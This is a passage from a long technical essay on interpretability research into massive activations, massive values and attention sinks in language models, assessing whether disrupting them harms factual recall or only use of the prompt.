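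GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking (generating intermediate reasoning before the answer). Across the models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. A long passage may also help a model guess. Still, when Calderon and colleagues asked the reversed questions as multiple choice, the models did no worse than on the direct ones, which suggests that they had the information but could not produce it unaided.

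Massive activations are unlikely to explain these failures. The models failed more often on obscure facts than on popular ones, and more often when a question reversed the direction. Massive activations are equally present when a model succeeds and when it fails, so they can't account for the difference by themselves. At most, they could be necessary for recalling any fact, as they are for nearly everything else these models do.

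The argument also covers only the massive activations, and a spike token has thousands of other channels that may hold information about the subject. Before the step-up block, later tokens can obtain the spike token's content in the usual way. After it, normalisation shrinks these other channels so much that later blocks can use very little of them, although a head with very large weights for them could still recover some of their content.

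### What if the subject is the first token?

This matters in practice when the subject is a single token at the very beginning of the prompt, as in "Paris is a city in" without a start token. "Paris" is then the subject's last token, where the model should assemble facts about the city, but it is also almost certainly a spike token. From the step-up block onwards, its normalised hidden state is nearly the same as that of "Rome" in the same position.

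The massive activations still can't indicate which city it is, but they make the information about the city harder to use. The model could answer most simply if later tokens, such as "is", copied the content of "Paris" before the step-up block. LLaMA2-7B, whose step-up block is in layer 2, has only two attention blocks for this copying, while Qwen3 8B has seven.

Choe and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. When they restricted causal tracing to 100 prompts with single-token subjects, the token immediately after the subject became more important in all the models they tested. They suggest that a one-token name has too few positions to build up the fact, so the model continues building it at the next token. If so, the effect should appear wherever the subject is in the prompt, but if the step-up block is responsible, it should appear mainly when the subject is the first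 token. Comparing prompts that begin with the subject to prompts that don't would show which explanation is right.

Multi-token names are less of a problem. If "Krasnodar" begins the prompt, its first token becomes a spike token, but its last token does not and can collect the rest of the name early on. Geva and colleagues analysed prompts that begin with the subject separately and found that subject information reached the last token of the prompt in the usual range of layers. Multi-token names can produce this result even if single-token names behave differently.

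A start token should remove the difficulty, because it takes the first position and leaves "Paris" as an ordinary token. No study appears to have measured factual recall with and without one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) comes close by comparing models trained both ways. After the longer of two training runs, their scores on six general tests differed by at most about one percentage point, but none of the tests isolates recall or places the subject first. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) retrained a model with 1 billion weights so that its tokens could not attend to the start token. It reproduced memorised text from the beginning of a passage about as well as the original model, but reproducing text verbatim may work differently from recalling a fact.

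Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by asking models about single-token subjects at the beginning and in the middle of a prompt, with and without a start token. They would need some models trained with a start token and some trained without one, because removing the token from a model that has always had one can cause severe damage unrelated to factual recall.

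## Does damaging massive values spare stored knowledge?

Jin and colleagues tested both stored facts and facts from the prompt, but they damaged massive values, the large numbers inside an attention head's queries and keys, rather than massive activations. After they overwrote the massive values in three models, the models failed almost completely at tasks that depend on the prompt but still answered most factual questions correctly. They conclude that massive values are crucial for using knowledge from the prompt and matter much less for recalling stored knowledge. However, a model can get about half of these factual questions right by guessing, so the models lost more knowledge than their scores suggest.

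### How large is a massive value?

For each dimension d of a head (128 in LLaMA2-7B), Jin and colleagues combine its entries at all n tokens of a text into one length:

M_d = √(q_1d² + q_2d² + … + q_nd²)

Here q_sd is the query's entry in dimension d at token s. Dimension d counts as a massive value if M_d is more than five times the average over all the head's dimensions. The same definition applies to keys.

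This threshold is far lower than the one for massive activations, which must be about 1,000 times the median. If 127 dimensions each have a length of 1, a 128th qualifies with a length of 5.2. The definition also covers a whole text, so it mostly picks out dimensions that are large at many tokens. In this respect, massive values resemble outlier features more than they resemble massive activations.

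A value of this size can still determine where a head attends, because the attention score is based on the dot product of the query and the key. Suppose both vectors contain 1 or −1 at random in 127 dimensions and 5.2 in the last. The last dimension adds about 27 to the dot product, while the other 127 largely cancel and typically add or subtract about 11 in total.

### Why rotary position encoding matters

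Jin and colleagues trace massive values to rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which gives attention heads information about the distance between tokens. It divides a head's 128 dimensions into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. For each further token, pair j turns by

θ_j = 10000^(−2j/128) radians, with j running from 0 to 63

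The fastest pair completes a full circle about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. (Some newer models replace 10,000 with a larger number, which slows most pairs further.)

When a query at position m meets a key at position n, a pair contributes

|q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n) × θ_j)

to the score before scaling, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two points and φ is the angle between them before rotation. In the fastest pair, a shift of three tokens turns the angle by 172 degrees and almost reverses the sign of the contribution. In the slowest, a shift of 1,000 tokens turns it by less than 7 degrees. A head can therefore use a large value in a slow pair to find matching content at almost any distance. Some models leave part of each vector unrotated, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes that part as matching meaning regardless of position.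 A slow pair does nearly the same.

Other evidence supports this division of labour. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) reports that heads attending to tokens at a fixed distance depend least on the 22 slowest of 64 pairs. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, cite earlier work which found that heads that match content rely mainly on slow pairs.

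Jin and colleagues found massive values in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Phi-3 and GPT-NeoX models, which all use rotary encoding, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which do not. They say on their project page that rotary encoding is both necessary and sufficient for massive values, and present GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX as differing only in this respect. But GPT-NeoX is also much larger. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without rotary encoding.

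Jin and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern of massive values in every layer before and after applying the rotation, so the rotation itself doesn't cause them. The model must have learned query and key weights that produce these values, presumably because rotary encoding made them useful during training.

The massive values form two mirrored clusters, one in each half of the vector. This fits the way many models implement rotary encoding. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), the four models it examines pair dimension j with dimension j + 64, so the two members of a slow pair lie in different halves. Jin and colleagues place the massive values in slow pairs in their main text, but their appendix describes bright lines in "high-frequency regions" of similar plots, which would mean fast pairs. The first description fits their argument and the other studies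 better.

### Overwriting the largest values

A language model processes the whole prompt before generating its answer one token at a time. Jin and colleagues intervened only in the first phase, because disrupting both phases would have impaired the model's basic ability to generate text. At every token and in every head, they replaced the largest entry of the query with the average of all query entries, and they also disrupted the keys. Their formula replaces one entry per vector, whether or not its dimension passes the five-times threshold.

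The model stores the prompt's damaged keys and reuses them for each token it generates, so a long answer depends on them throughout.

Four tests measured contextual knowledge. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, AQUA-RAT contains algebra problems with five answer choices, and IMDB contains film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative. The fourth, the passkey test, used passkeys of 6, 12 and 48 digits in prompts of up to 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens.

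To test parametric knowledge, Jin and colleagues used 1,496 statements from Marks and Tegmark's Cities dataset. They also had a language model write yes/no questions on four other topics, checked them by hand, and kept 200 per topic. The table shows accuracy before and after the disruption.

| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9% → 4.0% | 86.6% → 16.1% | 81.3% → 15.1% |
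| AQUA-RAT | 53.5% → 9.7% | 56.7% → 19.7% | 63.8% → 16.5% |
| Passkey | 100% → 0–9% | 100% → 0–9% | 100% → 0–2% |
| IMDB | 95.4% → 11.0% | 96.8% → 6.5% | 94.7% → 1.8% |
| Cities | 99.4% → 88.2% | 97.7% → 81.5% | 99.7% → 76.4% |
| Sports | 95.0% → 74.5% | 95.0% → 74.0% | 91.0% → 73.5% |
| Art | 93.5% → 64.0% | 96.0% → 69.5% | 84.0% → 68.0% |
| Technology | 92.5% → 74.9% | 90.0% → 71.0% | 81.0% → 72.0% |
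| Celebrity | 95.0% → 73.0% | 93.5% → 71.0% | 92.5% → 82.0% |

As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries instead, and no score changed by more than 2.7 percentage points. If "smallest" means closest to zero, this is a weak control, because replacing a number near zero with an average near zero changes very little. A stronger control would change other entries by as much as the massive values were changed.

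The choice of replacement hardly mattered. In Llama3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4.0% with the average, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. In Gemma2-9B, it fell to 14.7% even with the maximum. So the damage probably comes from changing the massive values in any direction, not only from making them small.

### How much knowledge survived?

The Cities test asks whether a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true or false. Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement for each city, so a model that guesses scores about 50%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

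accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, and so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this measure, Llama3-8B's score fell from 98.8% before the disruption to 76.4% after it, a relative loss of about 23%. The next table gives the share of each above-chance score that was lost.

| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 23% | 34% | 47% |
| Sports | 46% | 47% | 43% |
| Art | 68% | 58% | 47% |
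| Technology | 41% | 48% | 29% |
| Celebrity | 49% | 52% | 25% |

Jin and colleagues describe the loss on Cities as 15–20%. The raw scores fell by 11% to 23%, and correcting for guessing doubles those figures. On art questions, Llama3-8B lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. These losses are substantial, though smaller than those on the passkey test, where every model lost at least 91%.

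The figures for the four smaller sets assume that half of the answers are "yes". Jin and colleagues don't report the actual share, but the answer is "yes" for six of their twelve published examples. If 60% of the art answers were "yes", a model could score 60% by always answering "yes", and the damaged Llama3-8B's 64% would be only four points better. With 200 questions, a score near 70% also has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points.

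On IMDB, where guessing would again give 50%, the damaged models scored between 1.8% and 11%. Losing the ability to judge reviews would not by itself explain such low scores. The published outputs suggest that the models stopped giving usable answers, rather than recognising the sentiment and nearly always giving the opposite answer. Gemma2-9B offered to help develop an idea for a film, and Llama3-8B produced more review text or repeated its instructions. Llama3-8B's 9.7% on AQUA-RAT, where guessing gives 20%, probably has a similar cause.

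These results don't contradict Jin and colleagues, because ignoring an instruction is a failure to use the prompt. But they don't show that the models could no longer tell a good review from a bad one. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities that a damaged model gives to "Positive" and "Negative", regardless of what it would write.

### Do the tests differ only in the kind of knowledge?

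The contextual tests are also longer and harder. A Cities prompt has about 20 tokens, whereas a film review can run to several hundred. A model answers a Cities question with one word, but a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps to solve. A passkey answer counts only if every digit is correct.

These differences alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose the damage leaves a model with a 70% chance of getting each step right, whatever kind of knowledge the step needs. The model would solve a five-step problem 17% of the time and copy a six-digit passkey 12% of the time. But it would get 85% of true-or-false questions right if each took one step, because it would guess half of the remaining 30% correctly. These numbers are similar to the damaged models' scores, even though the example assumes that stored facts have no special protection.

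Prompt length can't be the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues also gave models logic problems about as short as the Cities prompts, such as "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?", with three possible answers. The disruption reduced accuracy from 77% to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 12% in Mistral-7B. These scores are again far below chance (33%), so the models probably often failed to choose any of the three answers.

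To answer a Cities question, such as whether Krasnodar is in Russia, a model must also understand the prompt before it can use the stored fact. Some of the loss on Cities may therefore come from misreading the prompt rather than failed retrieval. The task is also easier than factual recall because the prompt supplies the country. Asking the models to complete "The city of Krasnodar is in" would have tested recall directly, with almost no chance of guessing correctly.

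The best evidence for Jin and colleagues' conclusion comes from a test in which the prompt contradicts a stored fact. They told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States, counting the real location as correct. Intact versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50%, and the damaged versions scored clearly higher. Reading the prompt poorly or favoring one answer would not by itself raise the score above 50%, so the damaged models must have used stored knowledge while giving less weight to the false sentence.

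The intact models may have based their answers on the false sentence in the prompt, although Jin and colleagues describe them as guessing at random. A model that does this will answer "no" about New York, which counts as an error, and "no" to questions whose original answer was "no", which counts as correct. If the set is balanced between "yes" and "no" answers, the model will score 50% without guessing.

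Distance could also explain part of this result. The false sentence comes before the question, so a model that had trouble only with more distant text would ignore it too. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can retrieve some stored facts when it no longer uses part of its prompt properly.

Another difficulty is that the disruption caused general damage. Llama3-8B's perplexity rose from 3.2 to 10.3 on AQUA-RAT, from 4.2 to 8.4 on GSM8K and from 8.4 to 112.6 on IMDB. Jin and colleagues give no such figures for the factual tests. Without those figures, or a comparison with another kind of damage that raises perplexity by the same amount, it is hard to tell whether massive values matter specifically for using context or whether any serious damage would lower scores more on these contextual tests than on the factual ones.

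### Evidence from compressed models

Jin and colleagues also compared three methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, in Llama3-8B. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to the model's activations, and SmoothQuant spreads out large activations before rounding. GPTQ does not specifically protect large values. AWQ and SmoothQuant preserved performance on all the tests. With GPTQ, scores on GSM8K and AQUA-RAT fell to about 75% of their original level, while scores on Cities, Sports and Celebrity hardly changed.

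This agrees with the disruption experiment but is weaker evidence. The methods differ in more than their treatment of massive values, and AWQ and GPTQ both round only the model's weights, not its queries and keys. Small errors would also lower scores more on problems with several steps than on yes/no questions. If rounding caused a mistake in 5% of steps, an otherwise perfect model would solve 77% of five-step problems but still score 97.5% on one-step questions with two possible answers.

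### What happens without rotary encoding?

Gelberg and colleagues found that rotary encoding is useful during training but that a model can do without it afterward. Their method, DroPE, removes the encoding from a trained model and then briefly continues training at the original text length. The model can still infer token order from the causal mask. In one comparison, 14,000 training steps with rotary encoding followed by 2,000 without it gave the same loss as 16,000 steps with it.

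Gelberg and colleagues removed rotary encoding without harming performance, which is surprising if rotary encoding causes massive values and models need those values to understand their prompts. In 2026, an independent researcher compared Llama-2-7B with a DroPE version of it to look for an explanation. The DroPE model had kept most of its massive values. On ten short texts, the number of massive query dimensions fell from about 1,476 to 901, and the number of massive key dimensions from 1,497 to 1,332.

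The researcher then replaced the largest massive dimension in each head with an average and repeated four of Jin and colleagues' tests on a smaller scale.

| Test | Questions | Llama-2-7B | DroPE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% → 57.5% | 79.0% → 88.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60.0% → 52.0% | 73.0% → 67.0% |
| IMDB | 100 | 44.0% → 5.0% | 30.0% → 15.0% |
| Passkey | 20 | 100% → 0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |

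For the ordinary model, the researcher reports that scores fell by an average of 94% on the contextual tests and 25% on the factual ones, and considers this a successful replication. But the 25% figure greatly understates the factual loss, again because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. If half of the Cities statements were true, guessing would score 50%, and Llama-2-7B lost 81% of its advantage over chance. Its final score was 57.5%, with a margin of error of about seven points, so it was barely better than guessing. On this evidence, disrupting massive values did not spare stored knowledge in Llama-2-7B.

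The Sports and IMDB results are even harder to use. The intact model scored only 60% on Sports, which left little knowledge to lose. On IMDB, both intact models scored below 50%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. This is unsurprising because the ordinary model was a base version not trained to follow instructions.

The DroPE version's passkey score, by contrast, stayed at 60% (12 out of 20), although a test this small could miss a change of 20 points or more. Its Cities score rose by 9.5 points. The researcher suggests that the massive values were left over from the original training and had begun to interfere. But the disruption may have corrected a tendency to favor "yes" or "no", which would raise accuracy without affecting knowledge.

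Massive values were not useless in the DroPE model. In a separate test, the researcher set all the massive query and key dimensions to zero. Perplexity rose from 1.49 to 22.7 in the DroPE version and from 1.30 to 1,508 in the ordinary model, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. (A starting perplexity of 1.30 is extremely low for ordinary text. The models may have memorised some of the passages, which included excerpts from famous novels.)

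A model's need for massive values depends on how it encodes position. The ordinary model used rotated queries and keys to process its prompt, and it failed without its largest values. The DroPE version appears to locate the passkey another way, though it was less reliable even with those values intact. If this result holds in larger tests, massive values are one way to use contextual knowledge but not a requirement for it.

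### Attention sinks and items in the prompt

Another experiment damaged attention sinks, which are more closely related to massive activations. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) trained two GPT-2 models and a Llama model with 1 billion weights from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, a model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven items.

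Salvatore and colleagues applied dropout, which randomly removes part of the attention, to layers with a strong sink, where the first token received more than 80% of a head's attention on average. Free recall got worse, especially for the beginning of the list, but performance on the running span task did not change significantly. The effect was weaker in the Llama model. In a related task, where the models had to continue a sequence taken from anywhere in the list, both GPT-2 models did significantly worse but the Llama model did not.

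Dropout in a whole layer affects everything its attention does, so the first test doesn't isolate the sink. In a second, more specific test on the smaller GPT-2 model, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention to one position at a time. Recall suffered across the entire list when they disrupted the first token, but only for the targeted item and its neighbours when they disrupted a position in the middle.

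This is evidence that sinks help models use information from all parts of a prompt, but it concerns only contextual knowledge. The lists were random, so the models had to recall items from the prompt rather than stored facts. The running span result also suggests that a model may need its sink less when the relevant items are close to the end of the prompt, as they are in a Cities question.

### From massive values to massive activations

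Massive values and massive activations may be connected through attention sinks. *TriAttention* (2026) reports that, before rotation, the queries and keys in most heads cluster around fixed points away from zero. In such a head, some dimensions have nearly the same value at every ordinary token. If a large constant in the keys lies in a slowly rotating pair of dimensions, it changes the scores of all ordinary tokens by about the same amount. A change shared by every token has no effect after softmax, but a spike token's key can be much shorter and may lack the constant. In that case, the constant affects how attention is divided between the spike token and the ordinary tokens.

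In the earlier ten-token example, the first token received 94% of the attention because it scored 1 and the others scored −4. Suppose the constant had lowered those other scores from 1. Overwriting it would return them to 1, and the first token's share would fall to 10%. This would fit the earlier findings that, in LLaMA2 models, spike tokens have short keys and ordinary tokens mostly have negative scores. *the curious case of the bos token* likewise attributes the start token's role as a sink to slow pairs.

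If sinks work this way in the models Jin and colleagues tested, overwriting massive values may have weakened the sinks. Irrelevant tokens would then have received more attention, and long prompts contain more of them. This could explain part of the difference between the passkey test and Cities. But Jin and colleagues didn't measure how much attention the first token received after the disruption, so this remains a hypothesis.

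Their results also can't show whether massive values carry information about the prompt or act as constants. Replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm, while replacing massive values with an average was disastrous, but the two averages aren't comparable. Sun and colleagues gave each massive activation its own average over many texts, which preserved its size. Jin and colleagues used one average over all query entries, and that average should be close to zero. A comparable test would replace each massive dimension with its own average before rotation. If the model still worked, massive values would be mostly constants too.

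The factual scores carry over to massive activations even less well. Jin and colleagues changed queries and keys at every token, including those of the city's name, so a fall in the Cities score could come from damage at the name's tokens. Removing massive activations at the first token would affect those tokens only indirectly. Removing them also raised perplexity in LLaMA2-7B far more than Jin and colleagues' changes did, so knowledge that survived those changes might not survive the loss of massive activations.

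Evidence about massive values is easy to confuse with evidence about massive activations because the names are so similar. Shi and colleagues even use "massive values" in the full title of their paper on massive activations. But either can exist without the other. GPT-2 has massive activations but, according to Jin and colleagues, no concentrated massive values. OLMo-2-7B lacks massive activations, although it uses rotary encoding.

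## Can a model learn facts without massive activations?

A trained model fails without its massive activations because its later layers have learned to rely on them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model that never develops massive activations. If storing or recalling facts requires them, such a model should recall fewer facts than an ordinary one of similar size and training.

### An extra key and value

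Sun and colleagues trained a model of this kind in 2024, the small GPT-2 whose attention heads each have an extra learned key, k′, and value, v′. If q is the current token's query, and k_1 to k_n and v_1 to v_n are the keys and values of the tokens it can attend to, the head's output becomes

output = (e_1 v_1 + … + e_n v_n + e′ v′) / (e_1 + … + e_n + e′)

where e_j = exp(q · k_j / √d), e′ = exp(q · k′ / √d), and d is the length of a key. When no token matches the query, e′ can outweigh all the other terms, and the head then outputs roughly v′. An ordinary model gets a similar result from a spike token, whose key and value hardly vary.

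Three versions of GPT-2 performed equally well by the end of training: a standard one, one with a sink token added at the start of every text, and one with extra keys and values. The first two developed massive activations. In the third, the largest activations grew only gradually from layer to layer. This is weak evidence about whether a model can learn facts without massive activations, because a small GPT-2 knows few facts.

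### Changing the normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a better test in March 2026. They trained models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time, and also measured perplexity on web text.

| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key version | 92 | 10.0 |
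| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate for each attention channel | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate for each attention head | 186 | 10.1 |

Sandwich normalisation applies RMSNorm to a block's output as well as its input:

h_new = h + norm(F(norm(h)))

With 4,096 channels and gains of 1, no entry of a normalised vector can exceed √4,096, or 64, so a step-up block can't add thousands to a channel at once. In the query-key version, the model normalises the queries and keys instead of the block's whole input.

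DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately:

DyT(h_i) = γ_i × tanh(α h_i) + β_i

The model learns α, β and γ. Since tanh never exceeds 1, an input of 2,000 in one channel produces an output no larger than about γ_i. It has no effect on the other channels, so a massive activation in this design would no longer suppress the rest of the token's hidden state.

The largest activations in the altered models are 7 to 41 times smaller than in the standard model, and the altered models all predict text at least as well. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained the standard model for longer, on 200 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 9.5 and its largest activation fell to 1,848.

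The result for DynamicTanh is disputed. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens. Their standard model reached a loss of 1.964, while the DynamicTanh version did worse, at 2.216. The difference is large, equivalent to perplexities of about 7.1 and 9.2.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain much of the disagreement. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their DynamicTanh model successfully only at 0.0005, while their standard model used 0.0043. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard model, and DynamicTanh might also be stable at that rate. If so, DynamicTanh could match RMSNorm at low learning rates but be unable to benefit from higher ones.

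Qiu, Huang and colleagues also capped every number in the hidden state during training. With ordinary attention, a cap of 100 made training fail, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, to 1.970. But when they added gates to the attention blocks, the model trained successfully with a cap of 10. Its loss was 1.960, slightly lower than that of the standard model without a cap or gates.

No activation in the capped model could exceed 10, so it had no massive activations by any reasonable definition. Ordinary models seem to need large activations to train stably, but gates can largely replace them.

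### What perplexity can hide

Perplexity is only an indirect measure of factual knowledge, because most tokens in a text don't depend on a stored fact. Suppose 1% of tokens do, and a change in design halves the probability the model gives to each of them. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, which raises perplexity only from 10.0 to 10.07. The figures for the models with 7 billion weights could therefore hide a considerable loss of knowledge.

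Tests of general language ability can also miss such differences. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) compares two models with 0.5 billion weights, one trained only on web text and the other on a mixture with more knowledge-rich text. The two models scored about the same on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The second model did much better on a modified version of MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.

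### Gated attention and tests of knowledge

The best evidence about knowledge comes from gated attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each attention head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × σ(Wx), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

Here x is the current token's normalised hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights, and the output is multiplied entry by entry. When a head has nothing relevant to add, its factors can be close to zero, so it no longer needs a sink.

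They trained models with 15 billion weights, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The gates added 201 million weights. To check that any improvement didn't come from the extra size alone, they also trained a model with the same number of weights added as extra query heads.

| Measure | Standard | More query heads | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.026 | 5.953 | 5.761 |
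| HellaSwag | 73.07% | 73.59% | 74.64% |
| MMLU | 58.79% | 58.45% | 60.82% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 60.26% | 59.67% | 62.20% |

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) compares a standard model with a gated one. Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average peak activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Yet the gated model scored about two points higher than the standard one on both sets of exam questions.

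The advantage was smaller in models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks of the gated model so that both versions had the same number of weights. The gated model scored 59.61% on MMLU, compared with 59.10% for the version without gating, and 68.52% on C-Eval, compared with 68.19%. Differences this small could easily arise by chance between two training runs, but the scores show no sign that the gated model learned fewer facts.

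These exams test stored knowledge much more directly than perplexity does, although a model can sometimes answer by reasoning or by ruling out the alternatives.

The comparison shows that a model without massive activations can answer exam questions at least as well as one with them. It doesn't rule out that massive activations contribute to knowledge in an ordinary model, because the gates may also have improved the models in other ways, which could have made up for some harm from losing the massive activations.

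Qiu, Huang and colleagues used similar exams to study outlier features, the channels that are large at many tokens. All the models in this comparison already had gated attention, which suppresses massive activations. Adding a second gate after every RMSNorm shrank the outlier features too. In a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 61.7% on a revised version of MMLU and from 16.4% to 19.1% on SuperGPQA, a set of harder questions. In a model with 24 billion weights, the gains were 2.2 and 0.2 points. Strong outlier features therefore don't seem to be necessary for factual knowledge either.

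Qiu, Huang and colleagues also report that two released models, Qwen3-Next and GPT OSS, have no massive activations, but their plots average hidden states over all layers, which could hide values that are large in only a few. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did find massive activations in GPT OSS. Released models are also a poor test because they usually differ in training data as well as design.

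Rizwan and colleagues compared newer attention designs in September 2026, but they tested contextual knowledge rather than stored facts. They trained four models with about 1 million weights to find a value in the prompt when given its key, such as the symbol paired with it earlier in the text. Adding gates cut the average peak activation from 74.9 to 36.2, while accuracy fell from 32.0% to 28.1%. Picking a value from the prompt at random would score 25%, so neither model had learned the task well. Two hybrid designs that mostly used linear attention scored below 10%.

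The gates also did not clearly reduce the sink in these small models. They stayed 69% open on average, compared with 12% in the much larger models of Qiu, Wang and colleagues. Rizwan and colleagues trained their models for only 1,500 steps, and the models had apparently not learned to close the gates.

### Masking the first token

Shi and colleagues tried a milder intervention on an existing model, Qwen3-4B. They further trained (fine-tuned) it on instruction-following examples. They then set some of the first token's channels to zero in the input to each attention block, starting at the layer where massive activations first appear. They chose the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains. The hidden state kept its massive activations.

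They applied this mask either during testing alone or during both fine-tuning and testing. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Without the mask, the fine-tuned model scored 53.77%.

| Channels masked | Only when testing | During fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.32% | 55.01% |
| 70% | 54.17% | 55.02% |
| 100% | 27.72% | 52.40% |

The rise from 53.77% to 54.32% is too small to mean much, although Shi and colleagues saw similar improvements on several other tests. It is more surprising that masking 70% of the channels did no harm, perhaps because the mask missed the channels that matter most. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that channels with very large activations often have unusually small gains, as low as 0.004 in one model, so a mask that starts with the largest gains would reach them last. Shi and colleagues also report that masking the channels with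 the largest activations clearly lowered performance.

In the last row, every channel is masked, so the attention blocks receive only zeros from the first token and its massive activations can't affect any other token. When Shi and colleagues did this without further training, the model fell almost to chance. But when the mask was also present during fine-tuning, the model kept about 95% of its advantage over guessing.

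The facts were probably still in the weights, and the rest of the network probably learned to use them without input from the first token. Fine-tuning on instructions is unlikely to have retaught the model thousands of exam facts. Other tokens might have developed massive activations during fine-tuning and taken over the first token's role. Checking the masked model's hidden states would show whether they did.

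Even the collapse without further training may not have been a loss of knowledge. In a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on mathematics, accuracy on the GSM8K problems was 20.3% before every channel was masked and 20.9% after. It is unclear why masking made one version collapse but not the other.

### When massive activations appear in training

If massive activations help a model learn facts, they should appear before or while it learns them. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the growth of these activations in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, using copies of each model saved throughout its 143,000 training steps.

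None of the models had massive activations before training. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio of the largest activation to the median typically peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it kept rising until the end, but more and more slowly. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted the ratio r at step t with the formula

r(t) = A × exp(−bx) × log(x) + K, where x = ct + t_0

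The formula's five constants, A, b, c, t_0 and K, differ from layer to layer. On average, the formula accounted for 98.4% of the variation over time, but with so many adjustable constants, it describes the curves without explaining them. A model's design predicted the final level K fairly well, but it hardly predicted c, which largely determines when the peak occurs.

The ratio can rise even while the massive activation is shrinking. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained a model with 51 million weights in which one layer's largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined. The ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

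They divide the process into birth, growth and consolidation. Which channels become massive at birth depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had entirely different top three channels: 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the final top three were already the top three by about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training.

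During growth, training strengthens the weights that write to these channels, while weight decay shrinks them by a fixed fraction at each step. In the model with 51 million weights, the fractional push from training appeared to fall with the square of the activation's size, m. The activation peaks when push and decay are equal:

C / m² = λ, and so m = √(C / λ)

Here λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. Quadrupling λ should therefore halve the peak, and McClendon and colleagues found almost exactly this relationship when they varied λ.

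During consolidation, most of the other large channels shrink. In Pythia-410M, the top three channels accounted for 55% of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. (Strictly, this is the sink token, which is usually but not always the first.)

If three models learn from the same text but by chance use different channels for their massive activations, no particular channel can be essential to a particular fact. McClendon and colleagues didn't test what the three models knew, but the models' factual knowledge probably didn't differ as completely as their channels did.

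### When a model learns facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on many differently worded biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then measured how well it predicted each person's attributes in wordings it had not seen for that person. This tests stored facts directly, because the model can't work out an invented person's birthplace from anything else.

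The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value was, such as which cities were more frequent birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the best score possible without knowing anything about individuals. Finally, it began to learn which attributes belonged to whom. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention. To learn where someone was born, a model must connect the place to the tokens of the person's name. During the plateau, the model's attention to those tokens slowly increased. They then trained new models using attention weights from copies of the first model saved at different points in its training. A new model given weights from after the plateau had no plateau. One given weights from very early in training learned more slowly than one given untrained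 weights, probably because the early model attended to words such as "born in" rather than the name.

### Comparing the two timelines

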